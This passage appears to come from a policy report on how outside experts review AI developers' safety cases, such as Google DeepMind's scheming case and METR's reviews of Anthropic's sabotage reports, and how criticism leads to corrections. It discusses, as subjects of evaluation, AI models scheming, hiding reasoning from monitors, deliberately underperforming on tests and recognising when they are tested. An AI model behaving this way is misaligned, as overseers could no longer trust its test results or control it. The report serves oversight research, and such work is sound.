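Developers need some recourse, because a reviewer could leak a method for defeating safeguards or publish a damaging falsehood. The agreement should list the kinds of information it protects and let the developer seek an urgent court order to stop their release. A reviewer who leaks deliberately should also lose the safe harbour. If a reviewer promptly reports an accidental leak, the response should be repairs and perhaps tighter security, since heavy penalties would encourage people to hide mistakes.

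The developer should be able to check a draft for factual errors and ask for corrections. It should be able to sue over a published false statement only if the reviewer knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. American courts already apply that standard to statements about public figures, but they are inconsistent about who counts as one. They treated Gino as a public figure and Croce as a private one. Writing the standard into the agreement would avoid a dispute over whether the developer is a public figure.

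This rule would still leave dishonest or reckless reviewers liable. In the only one of the nine cases that the plaintiff won, a thesis adviser had accused a doctoral student of falsifying data. The adviser had access to the data but produced no evidence, and repeated the accusation to people with no role in the matter. A jury awarded the student $160,000.

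## Carrying out the review and publishing it with the reply

Once reviewers have access and protection, they need a procedure for getting from a first reading to a published verdict. Most of the steps can come from two existing reviews. Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming safety case from public documents, with little contact with the company. METR spent just over two months reviewing Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, using confidential documents and answers from staff.

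### Separate readings and a scope check

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the steps Barrett and colleagues took. Some of the six reviewers had never worked on a safety case, so the team began by studying how such arguments work. The team used Assurance 2.0, a framework under which a safety case is complete only when no credible doubt could still change its conclusion.

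Each member then read Google DeepMind's document alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these lists contained many of the objections the team later developed, and the more experienced members spotted more of them. An organiser with little time should therefore have several experienced people read the document separately before trying anything more elaborate. At the end of the project, the team returned to the lists and found points it had never followed up. For example, the safety case assumes a model either can or can't scheme, although a model might be partly able to.

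The reviewers next had to establish what the safety case covered. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they set their own threshold of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind's staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Gmail. The main claim in the argument diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the abstract used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable", and most of the text was about harm from scheming.

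Google DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not specify any measurable sign that would invalidate it sooner. This is a serious omission because the argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to improve some of them. For instance, developers have a reason to improve a model's understanding of its own situation, because it makes the model a more useful agent.

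### How the model could cause harm

Before testing the argument in detail, the team brainstormed its own ideas of how a model inside Google might cause severe harm and developed four of them. In some, the model does the damage directly, for example by disrupting Google's services. In others, it weakens the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness.

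Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to do this themselves and then compare the results with the developer's own analysis. A reviewer who starts with the developer's list is more likely to overlook what it leaves out. Reviewers can also use the exercise to decide how demanding the review should be. The team rated how severe the harm could be, how exposed the system was to dangerous situations and how well people could control the outcome, as engineers do for car safety. It concluded that the safety case needed rigorous evidence.

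### The search for defeaters

Two members each took one branch of the argument, questioned every step and then criticised the other's work. The team also read the sources Google DeepMind cited. Those on situational awareness supported the claims that it matters for safety and comes in degrees, but they didn't show that "basic" awareness was the minimum needed for severe harm.

The reviewers' most important objection was to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to do so. They cited the CrowdStrike failure, which cost the British economy an estimated $2 billion or more, and an accident at the trading firm Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, Knight deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody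 with access to a powerful system caused severe harm without stealth because the usual checks failed.

Knight Capital is a weaker example than the team suggests, because the loss was less than half of the team's own threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike meets the threshold, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Google DeepMind could still defend a narrower claim, because both events were accidents at other companies and Google may check changes more carefully. Causing such a failure deliberately might also take skill, since it would require finding a flaw that the checks would miss. But a deliberate flaw can look like an honest mistake until it does its damage. The objection therefore shows that Google DeepMind needed evidence about its own oversight, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused a disaster.

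### Weighing the test results

The team next asked how strongly the test results supported the claims. A result supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The strength of the support is the ratio

P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false).

Suppose a model without expert stealth has a 90% chance of failing a set of stealth tests, and a model with it has a 30% chance. The ratio of these chances is 3, so a reviewer who was 50% confident that the model lacked the ability should become 75% confident after seeing it fail. But a capable model might fail on purpose. If that possibility raises its chance of failure to 60%, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the reviewer's confidence should rise only to 60%.

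Barrett and colleagues used verbal grades instead of publishing such numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked expert stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They graded the evidence on situational awareness the same way.

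### Arguing the opposite case

Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model. In the first, the team argued that the tests were narrow and could not rule out deliberate underperformance. In the second, it disputed the comparison with human employees because AI systems can produce more work than people can review, many copies may share the same fault, and human supervisors get tired of alerts or trust the machine too much. In the third, it argued that testing a product is not enough without evidence about how the company builds and manages it. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power require such evidence.

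These arguments repeat some of the earlier objections, but to write them, reviewers have to show how the objections fit together and which conclusion they threaten. If reviewers only listed forty separate doubts, readers would have to work that out themselves.

### Which steps were worth the time

The two team members who weighed the evidence valued the discipline but found the outputs "not directly useful", and the team recommends the step only if time permits. In a short review, reviewers could instead ask, for each major test, whether they would expect the same result if the claim were false.

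The team also lost time because it lacked contact with Google DeepMind. It had to write its own system description and risk analysis because the company had published neither in full. With closer contact, the reviewers could have rejected the document early and asked for the missing material. Reviewers with access should therefore do the scope check in the first week and send the developer their questions before starting anything else. They should still sketch the risks themselves to avoid adopting the developer's assumptions.

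### Objections to a document that may have been research

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. The company cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro but describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers applied the standards for a release decision anyway, and some of their objections depend on that choice.

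| Objection | If the document supported a release | If it was only research |
|---|---|---|
| The stealth premise rests on a brief analogy | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The cited sources don't establish the minimum level of situational awareness | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The tests say little about ability in real use | Succeeds | Succeeds, because the paper draws a conclusion about real use |
| "Severe harm" and "internal deployment" are undefined | Succeeds | Partly succeeds; a general method can leave some details open |
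| There is no proof that the model didn't underperform deliberately | Partly succeeds; good evidence should be enough | Partly succeeds; the paper should discuss the limitation |
| There is no estimate of the remaining risk or evidence about company procedures | Succeeds | Mostly fails; a research paper needn't supply these |

The objections to the paper's reasoning apply whether it was only research or also supported a decision, but the objections about missing engineering documents depend on how the company used it. Google DeepMind can't rely entirely on the defence that the paper was research, because citing it in a model card gives readers reason to treat it as evidence that the model is safe. Developers could prevent this confusion by stating at the top of a safety case which decision, if any, it supports.

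### METR's ratings and grades

METR organised its 2025 review around 16 claims in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For each claim, it asked whether the reasoning supported it, whether the information was adequate and clearly presented, and whether METR itself agreed, taking into account evidence from elsewhere. It fully agreed with 14 of the claims and mostly agreed with the other two.

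One of those two claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR found the information sufficient but had a significant issue with Anthropic's reasoning. A model that struggles with complex deception might still learn to conceal a simple misaligned thought without writing anything down. Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk. A single overall grade would have hidden either the agreement or the objection.

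METR also graded each issue by its effect on the report's main conclusion.

| Grade | Meaning | Example from the 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the main conclusion | Anthropic treated Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign of limited ability, but the two have little to do with each other |
| Significant | Casts real doubt on a claim, but not on the main conclusion | Anthropic didn't explain how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research |
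| Critical | Likely to change the main conclusion | None |

One weakness of these grades is that they can depend on evidence from outside the developer's report, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have thought the chance was 40%, which is not a "very low" risk. METR graded this issue significant because outside evidence had convinced it that the conclusion was right. Without that evidence, it would have asked for much more information and graded some issues critical if the answers were inadequate.

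A developer can present poor evidence and still avoid a critical grade if the model turns out to be safe for reasons the developer's report doesn't give. Reviewers should grade each issue on the developer's evidence, then use everything they know to give a separate verdict on the conclusion.

### Why 23 issues became 12

An earlier version of METR's 2025 review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The total fell by 11, or 48%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic corrected 11 problems.

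But METR notes that some of the final 12 issues were new. If four were new, for example, 15 of the original 23 must have disappeared, or 65%. An issue can also disappear without being corrected. Reviewers may drop it because the developer gives them a good explanation in private, because they decide they were wrong, or because they merge it with another. The count of significant issues also falls when reviewers downgrade one to minor. Anthropic also dealt with some points that METR had raised in conversation or other messages, and these may never have been counted. The figures show that the report changed a good deal during the review, but we can't calculate a correction rate from them.

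### Reviewing the original and the revision

In 2026, METR made corrections easier to count by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the original on February 11, received a draft review two weeks later, and produced the revision on March 3. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers the original and lists 8 significant and 15 minor issues. METR's second review covers the revision and lists every issue that METR removed, 2 significant and 6 minor. Anthropic's edits therefore resolved 8 of the 23 issues, or 35%.

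The revision improved METR's rating of one of Anthropic's four main claims, that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR didn't change its overall conclusion and remained uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of the resolved issues concerned unclear or unexplained statements, which a developer can rewrite in a week. Several unresolved issues required new evidence, such as a study of how the model behaves when it recognises a test. A 35% correction rate over such a short period is weak evidence of how many problems Anthropic would eventually fix.

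METR used a separate label for issues that Anthropic had resolved in private correspondence but not in the report itself. The label keeps readers from mistaking a private explanation for a public correction. Private answers can also raise new doubts. Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability to carry out hidden side tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

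METR recommends that readers start with the review of the original report. That review shows what the developer produced before outsiders helped improve it. If reviewers published only their verdict on the final version, a developer could submit a careless draft and let them fix it without hurting its own reputation. Publishing only the original review would be unfair to the developer, because readers would see complaints it had already addressed.

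METR published another pair of reviews for the section on automated research. This time the second review covered edits that METR expected Anthropic to make, and it dropped one significant and one minor issue on that basis. METR promised a further update if other changes in the published report materially affected its opinions. It would be safer to wait for the revised text before dropping an issue, since an expected edit may not be made. Reviewers could also save readers from comparing two long documents by publishing a single list of issues with the status of each: open, fixed in the text, answered privately, or withdrawn.

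### How much to publish

Charnock and colleagues compare several levels of disclosure, from complete silence to a detailed report. The table covers the three levels at which the public learns something.

| What reviewers publish | What readers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the review occurred | The developer, purpose and dates | Readers may assume that the developer passed |
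| A summary | Also the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't examine the evidence behind the findings |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions | It takes longer to write and check for secrets |

Reviewers should normally publish a detailed report with a one-page summary at the front. A summary alone leaves too much room for bargaining over what to include. A developer might argue for leaving out a near miss because nobody was hurt, even if it revealed an important fault. A bare statement is acceptable only temporarily, such as while a developer repairs a weakness that attackers could exploit.

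A short review can be detailed if it gives specific evidence. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is short and relies on public information. Its reviewers agreed that the model probably couldn't replace the specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. But they noted that only three experts had given feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. They also estimated that one test had given human participants two to ten times the resources that the model received. Developers can act on criticisms this specific, and other experts can check them.

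Long reports can also have important gaps. METR and Redwood Research gave a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in, but their terms let OpenAI remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Whatever the format, the contract should prevent the developer from removing a finding because it is unfavourable.

### The developer's check before publication

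The developer should normally have no more than two weeks to check the complete draft for factual errors and confidential material, and silence should count as consent. The reviewers should decide whether to accept a factual correction and should report any change the developer required.

In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, for example, METR reworded one minor issue after Anthropic's check so that it revealed less about how training differed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR disclosed the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, though METR said it wanted to limit the developer's role in future reviews to redactions.

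Urgent findings shouldn't wait for publication. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some AI agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. Charnock and colleagues recommend that reviewers report to a named senior employee responsible for the company's response. If that person doesn't deal with a serious problem, the reviewers could go to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to the government. The agreement should set out these steps in advance, because reviewers who find an emergency will have no time to negotiate them.

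### The reply and the disagreements that remain

In 2025 Anthropic released its sabotage report together with METR's review and an internal review, so readers could compare all three. METR's reviews describe many of Anthropic's answers, but mostly in METR's words. The developer should write its own reply to each significant or critical issue and publish it with the review.

A useful reply makes specific commitments. Charnock and colleagues want it to state which recommendations the developer will adopt, who will carry them out and by when, and why the developer rejects any others. Thanking the reviewers and promising to take their comments seriously would not meet these requirements. If the developer misses the deadline, the reviewers should publish the review without a reply and note that none was received.

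Some disagreements will remain. For example, the reviewers may think a model could recognise a test without revealing it, while the developer considers this unlikely. The reviewers should describe the disagreement in terms both sides accept and name the evidence that would settle it, such as an experiment on a model trained to recognise tests. They can then say whether the reply changed their rating, and the exchange can end there. Reviewers who disagree with one another should record their disagreement in the same way instead of agreeing on vague wording.

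### A fixed vocabulary for the verdict

Since 2023, the biology journal *eLife* has had a policy of publishing any paper its editors send to reviewers, whatever the reviewers conclude, along with their reports and a short assessment. The authors can reply and decide whether to revise. The reviewers' influence therefore comes from what they tell readers, as it does for most reviewers of AI safety claims.

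Each *eLife* assessment uses fixed terms to rate the strength of the evidence and the importance of the findings separately. The terms for evidence, from strongest to weakest, are exceptional, compelling, convincing, solid, incomplete and inadequate. The terms for importance range from landmark down to useful. Separate ratings let reviewers describe an important claim with incomplete support, a combination that is likely to be common in AI safety.

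A fixed vocabulary also prevents accidental changes of meaning. In its 2025 review, METR described the risk from Opus 4 as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. Readers could easily miss the difference, but in 2026 Anthropic treated the two terms as separate ratings and moved from one to the other.

*eLife*'s choice of words has not worked well, however. For *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people with graduate degrees to score hypothetical studies described in these terms. Only 15% ranked the words for evidence in the intended order, and 20% did so for importance. It isn't obvious that "compelling" evidence is stronger than "convincing" evidence. With a plainer vocabulary, the shares rose to 67% and 62%. The researchers suggested that showing readers the whole scale might help further. The experiment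 did not test whether different reviewers would give the same paper the same rating.

Reviews of AI safety claims should therefore use plain, numbered terms and define them:

1. Very weak: the developer's evidence gives the claim little or no support.
2. Weak: the evidence supports only a narrower claim.
3. Moderate: the evidence supports the claim, but at least one significant issue is open.
4. Strong: only minor issues are open.
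5. Very strong: only minor issues are open, and the reviewers have checked the main results themselves.

Google DeepMind's evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked expert stealth in real use would rate 2 on this scale, because it mainly supported a claim about particular tasks.

### A one-page template

The summary page of a published review could follow this template. The example uses an invented claim about a model's ability to break into company networks.

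| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and model version | The March 3 version succeeds in fewer than 20% of attempts to break into small companies' networks |
| Decision it supports | Public release |
| Reviewers and conflicts | Five people from four fields, appointed and paid by an outside body; one worked for the developer until 2023 |
| Time and access | 18 days; the model without refusals, the unredacted test report and six staff interviews |
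| Requests refused | Training records; the developer cited trade secrets |
| Strength of the developer's evidence | 3 of 5, moderate |
| Reviewers' conclusion | Agree; the model solved 4 of 40 registered tasks, and the limit was 5 |
| Most serious open issue | Significant: no task involved outdated software; ten such tasks would settle it |
| Status of all issues | 9 raised: 4 fixed in the text, 1 answered privately, 1 withdrawn, 3 open |
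| Disagreement among reviewers | One would rate the evidence 2 because the tasks were too few |
| Redactions | Two, both marked; neither affects the conclusion |
| Developer's reply | Will run the ten extra tasks by May 1; the head of security is responsible |
| When the review expires | After six months, further training or a major new tool |
| Versions | Reviews of the original and revised reports, with dates and a list of changes |

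## Criticism after publication and whether errors get corrected

People can keep finding faults in a safety claim for as long as the model is in use. Researchers have counted how often criticism after publication leads to a correction in science, and it usually doesn't. A similar count now exists for AI developers, but it measures something different.

### Letters to journals

Editors decide which critical letters their journals publish. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, checked the rules at 330 leading journals. Only 207 accepted criticism of their papers in any form. Among journals that set limits on length or timing, the typical limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine* limited letters to 175 words, and *The Lancet* gave critics two weeks.

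The researchers then sampled 2,066 papers published in 2018 by the journals that accepted criticism. Only 39 of the papers, or 1.9%, linked to a published critique. There were 58 critiques in all, typically about 250 words long. Most disputed how the authors had interpreted their results, and 51 contained no new data or analysis, perhaps because few of the papers' authors had shared their data. The authors replied to 44 critiques and said in 41 of those replies that their conclusions stood. Two of the 58 critiques led to a correction.

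Some of those authors may have been right, since Hardwicke and colleagues did not judge the replies. The journals' limits on length and timing are harder to defend, and they would do more harm in AI. A critic who has rerun a developer's test needs room to describe that work, and the best evidence against a claim may appear only after people have used the model for months. A channel for criticising AI safety claims should therefore have no deadline and no strict word limit.

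### Who comments on PubPeer, and about what

PubPeer, the website from the Sarkar case, accepts anonymous and signed comments. Its founders launched it in 2012 for open discussion of research. According to The Scientist's *Concerns Raised Online Linger*, they were surprised by how many posts pointed out apparently serious problems.

Most papers never receive a comment. Figures in *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) imply that about 9,100 (6%) of roughly 154,000 papers in that branch of biology had received comments. The share is probably lower in fields with fewer suspect papers. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) attributes the lack of comments to incentives, because a careful comment takes its writer time while the benefit is spread across all readers. It suggests that a small rotating group of editors ask for a minimum number of reviews of each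 paper. AI developers publish few enough major safety reports that an organiser could do the same by paying two or three outsiders to criticise each one.

In *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023) sorted 17,244 papers by what PubPeer users had written about them. The comments alleged manipulated images or data for 64% of the papers, plagiarism or similar publishing fraud for 10%, and faulty methods for 7%. Another 15% drew ordinary scientific disagreement, and fewer than 1% drew praise.

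PubPeer's users mostly report problems they can see in the paper itself, such as the same image being used for two different experiments. Readers can inspect much less in a risk report, so opening a comment page won't help much unless developers also publish more of their evidence.

Anonymity probably explains some of PubPeer's success. A rival service, PubMed Commons, required real names and closed in 2018 because few people used it. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* surveyed AI researchers about commenting under their own names at a conference. Forty percent had withheld their comments entirely, and another 15% had commented despite feeling uncomfortable.

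### How often journals act on complaints

Ortega and Delgado-Quirós found that journals had published notices about 21.5% of the 14,290 papers in their study that faced allegations of error or misconduct. A notice could be a correction, a retraction or an expression of concern, which warns readers that a paper may be unreliable. Corrections came 296 days after the PubPeer comment, and retractions came after 541 days. Allowing for such delays, the researchers estimated that journals would eventually act on 34% of the flagged papers from 2019, but they got that figure by extending a straight-line trend.

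PubPeer doesn't check whether its users' accusations are true, so some of the other papers may have needed no notice. Two earlier studies looked only at papers in which official investigators had found misconduct, and journals had published notices for 73% and 83% of those. Proven cases are clearer and more serious, which accounts for some of the gap. Editors may also trust an official finding more than a stranger's comment. An AI developer might react the same way, so independent reviewers should rule on disputed criticisms.

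Whether a complaint leads to action depends heavily on who receives it. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had acted on 38% of its flagged papers and *Oncotarget* on 13%. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most new analysis finds* (2026) reports that retraction rates at large publishers differ by two orders of magnitude. Jonas Oppenlaender, who did the analysis, attributes the differences to editorial culture and detection methods as well as misconduct. A low retraction rate may therefore reflect either careful authors or inattentive editors.

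Critics find many of the papers that journals later retract. The blogger deevybee (2026) found that 58% of highly cited papers retracted between 2021 and 2025 already had a PubPeer comment. The comments didn't necessarily cause the retractions, but anyone who checked PubPeer would have seen a warning.

### Publicised and private complaints

Brookes (2014), in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, reported a largely unplanned comparison of public and private criticism. He ran an anonymous blog that described apparent data problems in 274 papers in the second half of 2012. Legal threats forced him to close it in January 2013, when he had documented problems in another 223 papers but not publicised them. His anonymous sources had reported both groups to the journals and to the authors' institutions. By December 2013, journals had corrected or retracted 23% of the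 publicised papers and 3.1% of the others.

This is better evidence than most, because the legal threats, not the strength of the complaints, decided which papers stayed private. But the groups still differed in several ways:

- The unpublicised papers were almost three years older on average, and journals seemed less likely to correct older papers.
- Complaints about them arrived later, so journals had about a year to act on them, compared with up to 18 months for some of the publicised papers.
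- Brookes couldn't confirm that every journal had received the complaint.
- The papers came from only 137 laboratory groups, and a journal that corrects one paper from a laboratory may then look at the rest.

Counting laboratories instead of papers reduces the effect of that clustering. Journals acted on at least one paper from 28 of the 75 publicised laboratories (37%) and from 6 of the 62 others (10%). That is still about a fourfold difference, down from sevenfold. Publicity probably makes corrections more likely, although Brookes ran the blog himself and nobody has repeated the study with random assignment.

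### Letters about switched outcomes

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested how journals handle complaints that are nearly all matters of fact, unlike the many complaints that editors can dismiss as matters of opinion. The researchers checked every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing the outcomes each team had promised to report with those it did report. They found undeclared differences in 58 of the 67 trials. For each of the 58, they sent the journal a short standard letter listing the differences, always within the journal's time limit.

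The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, or 40%. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online immediately, and the *BMJ* also formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days.

An AI developer could give some of the same replies that these editors gave. The *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the researchers one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* wrote that errors in a trial's registration were more a matter for the people who run the registries. All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that these trials had broken, but the endorsements meant little because nobody was responsible for enforcing them. One journal denied ever having required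 authors to comply.

Goldacre and colleagues also made mistakes. They published all their data and correspondence as they went, and acknowledged the two errors that readers found among their 756 reported discrepancies. A public log of criticisms would let readers correct the critics as well as the developer.

### Newer studies

Later projects reported problems in bulk and followed them up for longer. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) examined 608 papers on treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke. They judged 243 to be problematic, nearly always because of duplicated or altered images, and reported the problems on PubPeer and to the journals. By July 2025, up to two years later, journals had corrected 55 papers and retracted 19, together 30% of those judged problematic.

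Nine of the 55 corrected papers still had problems or had acquired new ones. In another case, the journal replaced an image without telling readers and added a notice only after the researchers complained. Counting corrections would have missed both failures, so someone other than the author should check each fix and keep the old version available.

Progress was slower in women's health. In *Publishers' post‐publication response to concerns regarding false data in women's health*, Mol, Shivantha and colleagues (2024) describe writing to editors and publishers about 732 suspect papers between 2017 and 2023. A later paper, *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, puts the total at almost 900. Publishers had reached a decision on less than a third, over a median of more than three years, and had decided only 13% within a year. About 85% of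 the decisions were retractions or expressions of concern. Most of the complaints that publishers decided were therefore sound, though publishers may have dealt with the clearest ones first.

### What AI developers do with outside findings

The best count for AI comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three colleagues, November 2026). It identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026.

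Because many findings don't call for any action, the researchers kept only adverse results from actual tests of an identifiable model or developer, and only those that might be a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the 211 remaining findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific response in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly connected it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 findings (86%). Of the 211 findings, 40 had been taken up in public policy, but only one case involved binding action.

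The 86% figure is based only on public records. Developers may have fixed some of the problems without announcing it, or announced a new safeguard without saying who had shown it was needed. A fix like the one to GPT-6.2 Astra, which the public knows about only from SecureBio, would not count as a response. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%, and outsiders could not tell.

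The missing records are still a problem because customers and governments can't tell whether a published hazard remains. They also make it easy for a developer to ignore a finding, since outsiders can't distinguish an unannounced repair from no repair.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table sets these results side by side, with the definition of a response in each case.

| Source | What critics had flagged | What counted as a response | Share |
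|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwicke and colleagues | 58 critiques published by journals | A correction | 3% |
| Brookes, private complaints | 223 papers | A correction or retraction | 3% |
| Brookes, publicised complaints | 274 papers | A correction or retraction | 23% |
| Ortega and Delgado-Quirós | 14,290 papers | A correction, retraction or expression of concern | 21.5% |
| Goldacre and colleagues | 58 misreported trials | Publication of the critics' letter | 40% |
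| Aquarius and colleagues | 243 papers | A correction or retraction | 30% |
| Belfer Center | 179 findings of significant risk | A specific, proportionate fix that the company documents and attributes | 14% |

The gap between 14% and 21.5% doesn't show that AI developers respond less often than journals, because the two rates were measured differently. The PubPeer figure includes unverified accusations, whereas the AI figure covers only test results that passed a filter for seriousness. An expression of concern counts as a response from a journal even though it repairs nothing, but a new safeguard doesn't count as a response from a developer unless the company credits the evaluator. The time allowed for a response also differs. Some of the AI findings were more than three years old when the study appeared, but the latest were about three months old.

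A journal corrects a paper by changing or withdrawing the text. An AI developer can repair a model but leave a false statement in its risk report, or correct the report while the model stays dangerous. A useful record for AI would track corrections to the report and the model separately.

### Public criticism of evaluation reports

Much of the criticism of AI evaluation reports appears on blogs and forums, where no editor can require the developer to respond. In 2025, for example, critics objected that developers gave test scores without explaining why those scores showed a model was safe. OpenAI reported that its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests. It concluded that o3 was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not state what score would have changed this conclusion.

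Critics also showed that developers had underestimated their models. Meta had concluded from low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. Other researchers then let the models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. When Meta published its next version of the tests, it acknowledged the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

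Google DeepMind made a more useful change when it recalculated a model's score on a test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, which raised the score from about 0.15 to about 0.72. It is unclear whether outside criticism prompted the change. Without a record linking criticisms to revisions, even a developer that listens to its critics gets no credit for doing so.

Structured criticism is easier to follow up. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. When a critic names an item in such a standard that a report leaves out, the developer knows what to add, and anyone can check whether the next report includes it.

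### From comment to logged issue

A better channel would have two levels, as Hardwicke and colleagues recommend for journals. On the first, people would post lightly moderated comments about a safety claim. On the second, moderators would turn the most informative comments into numbered issues that the developer has to answer. The *BMJ* already does something similar by printing selected online responses as letters.

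The outside body that appoints reviewers should run the channel, because a developer that moderated its own critics would have the same conflict of interest as a journal defending its papers. Commenters should be able to stay anonymous even to the moderators. Brookes describes an editor who refused to look into fabricated data unless Brookes let the journal use his name. The lead author sat on a panel that judged Brookes's grant applications. But some AI researchers in the conference survey complained that anonymity let authors praise their own papers and let rivals attack those papers. Moderators should therefore judge a comment by its evidence and ignore how many people agree with it.

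To become an issue, a comment should name the claim it disputes, explain the fault and include evidence that somebody else can check. Both experts and ordinary users should be able to contribute. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a proposal to combine many users' reports of problems with AI systems, because people use these systems in ways that developers can't fully anticipate. One user's report that a safeguard failed might be a mistake, but forty similar reports from different users would justify opening an issue.

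Each issue in the public log should show:

- the exact claim and model version
- the grade, using the scale of minor, significant and critical from METR's reviews
- the person at the developer who is responsible for it, identified at least by job title
- the dates for the developer's reply and for any fix
- the status of the document and, separately, of the model or safeguard
- who checked the fix, and how.

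Reasonable deadlines for a first reply would be 72 hours for a critical issue, two weeks for a significant one and a month for a minor one. Each deadline should run only from when a moderator opens the issue, so that developers don't have to answer every comment. A fix may take longer, but the first reply should give a date for it.

### Three permitted replies

The developer should have to choose one of three replies: accepted, disputed or cannot disclose. If it accepts an issue, it says what it will change and by when. The issue stays open until somebody outside the company checks the change.

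If the developer disputes an issue, it gives its reasons and names the evidence that would change its mind. At least two of the reviewers who examined the original claim would then rule on the dispute, along with someone who had no part in that review and so has no earlier verdict to defend. They could uphold the issue, reject it or leave it unresolved, and would record their reasons in the log.

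"Cannot disclose" is for cases where the answer depends on secret material. Such cases will be common, because critics can't always tell what a developer has removed. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's report on four developers omitted some supporting context without marking each omission, so a critic might object to a gap that the missing text would have filled. The developer should show the material to reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the reviewers should publish one sentence stating whether it answers the objection. If the developer refuses, it should lose the dispute. Otherwise, "cannot disclose" would become the easiest way to avoid answering.

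### Dangerous details and missed deadlines

Some comments will contain a working method for defeating a safeguard. Commenters should send these through a separate encrypted form, and moderators should quickly check every public comment before it appears. The log would immediately show that an issue exists, which claim it affects and how serious it might be, but not the method. Reviewers would set a date for publishing the details so that the issue doesn't stay confidential forever. If publication would still be dangerous by then, they would publish a reason for the delay and a new date.

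When a developer misses a deadline, the log should show the issue as overdue the same day. The outside body would write to the chief executive after another week and to the board after a month. Critical issues should go to the board as soon as they become overdue, and to the government if people are in immediate danger. A developer can ignore all of this if its participation is voluntary, although the overdue label would at least warn customers. The Belfer Center study of oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance concluded that formal requirements for response, repair and follow-up could make AI developers act more consistently. A law could require a reply by the deadline without telling the developer what to conclude.

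### When to withdraw a safety claim

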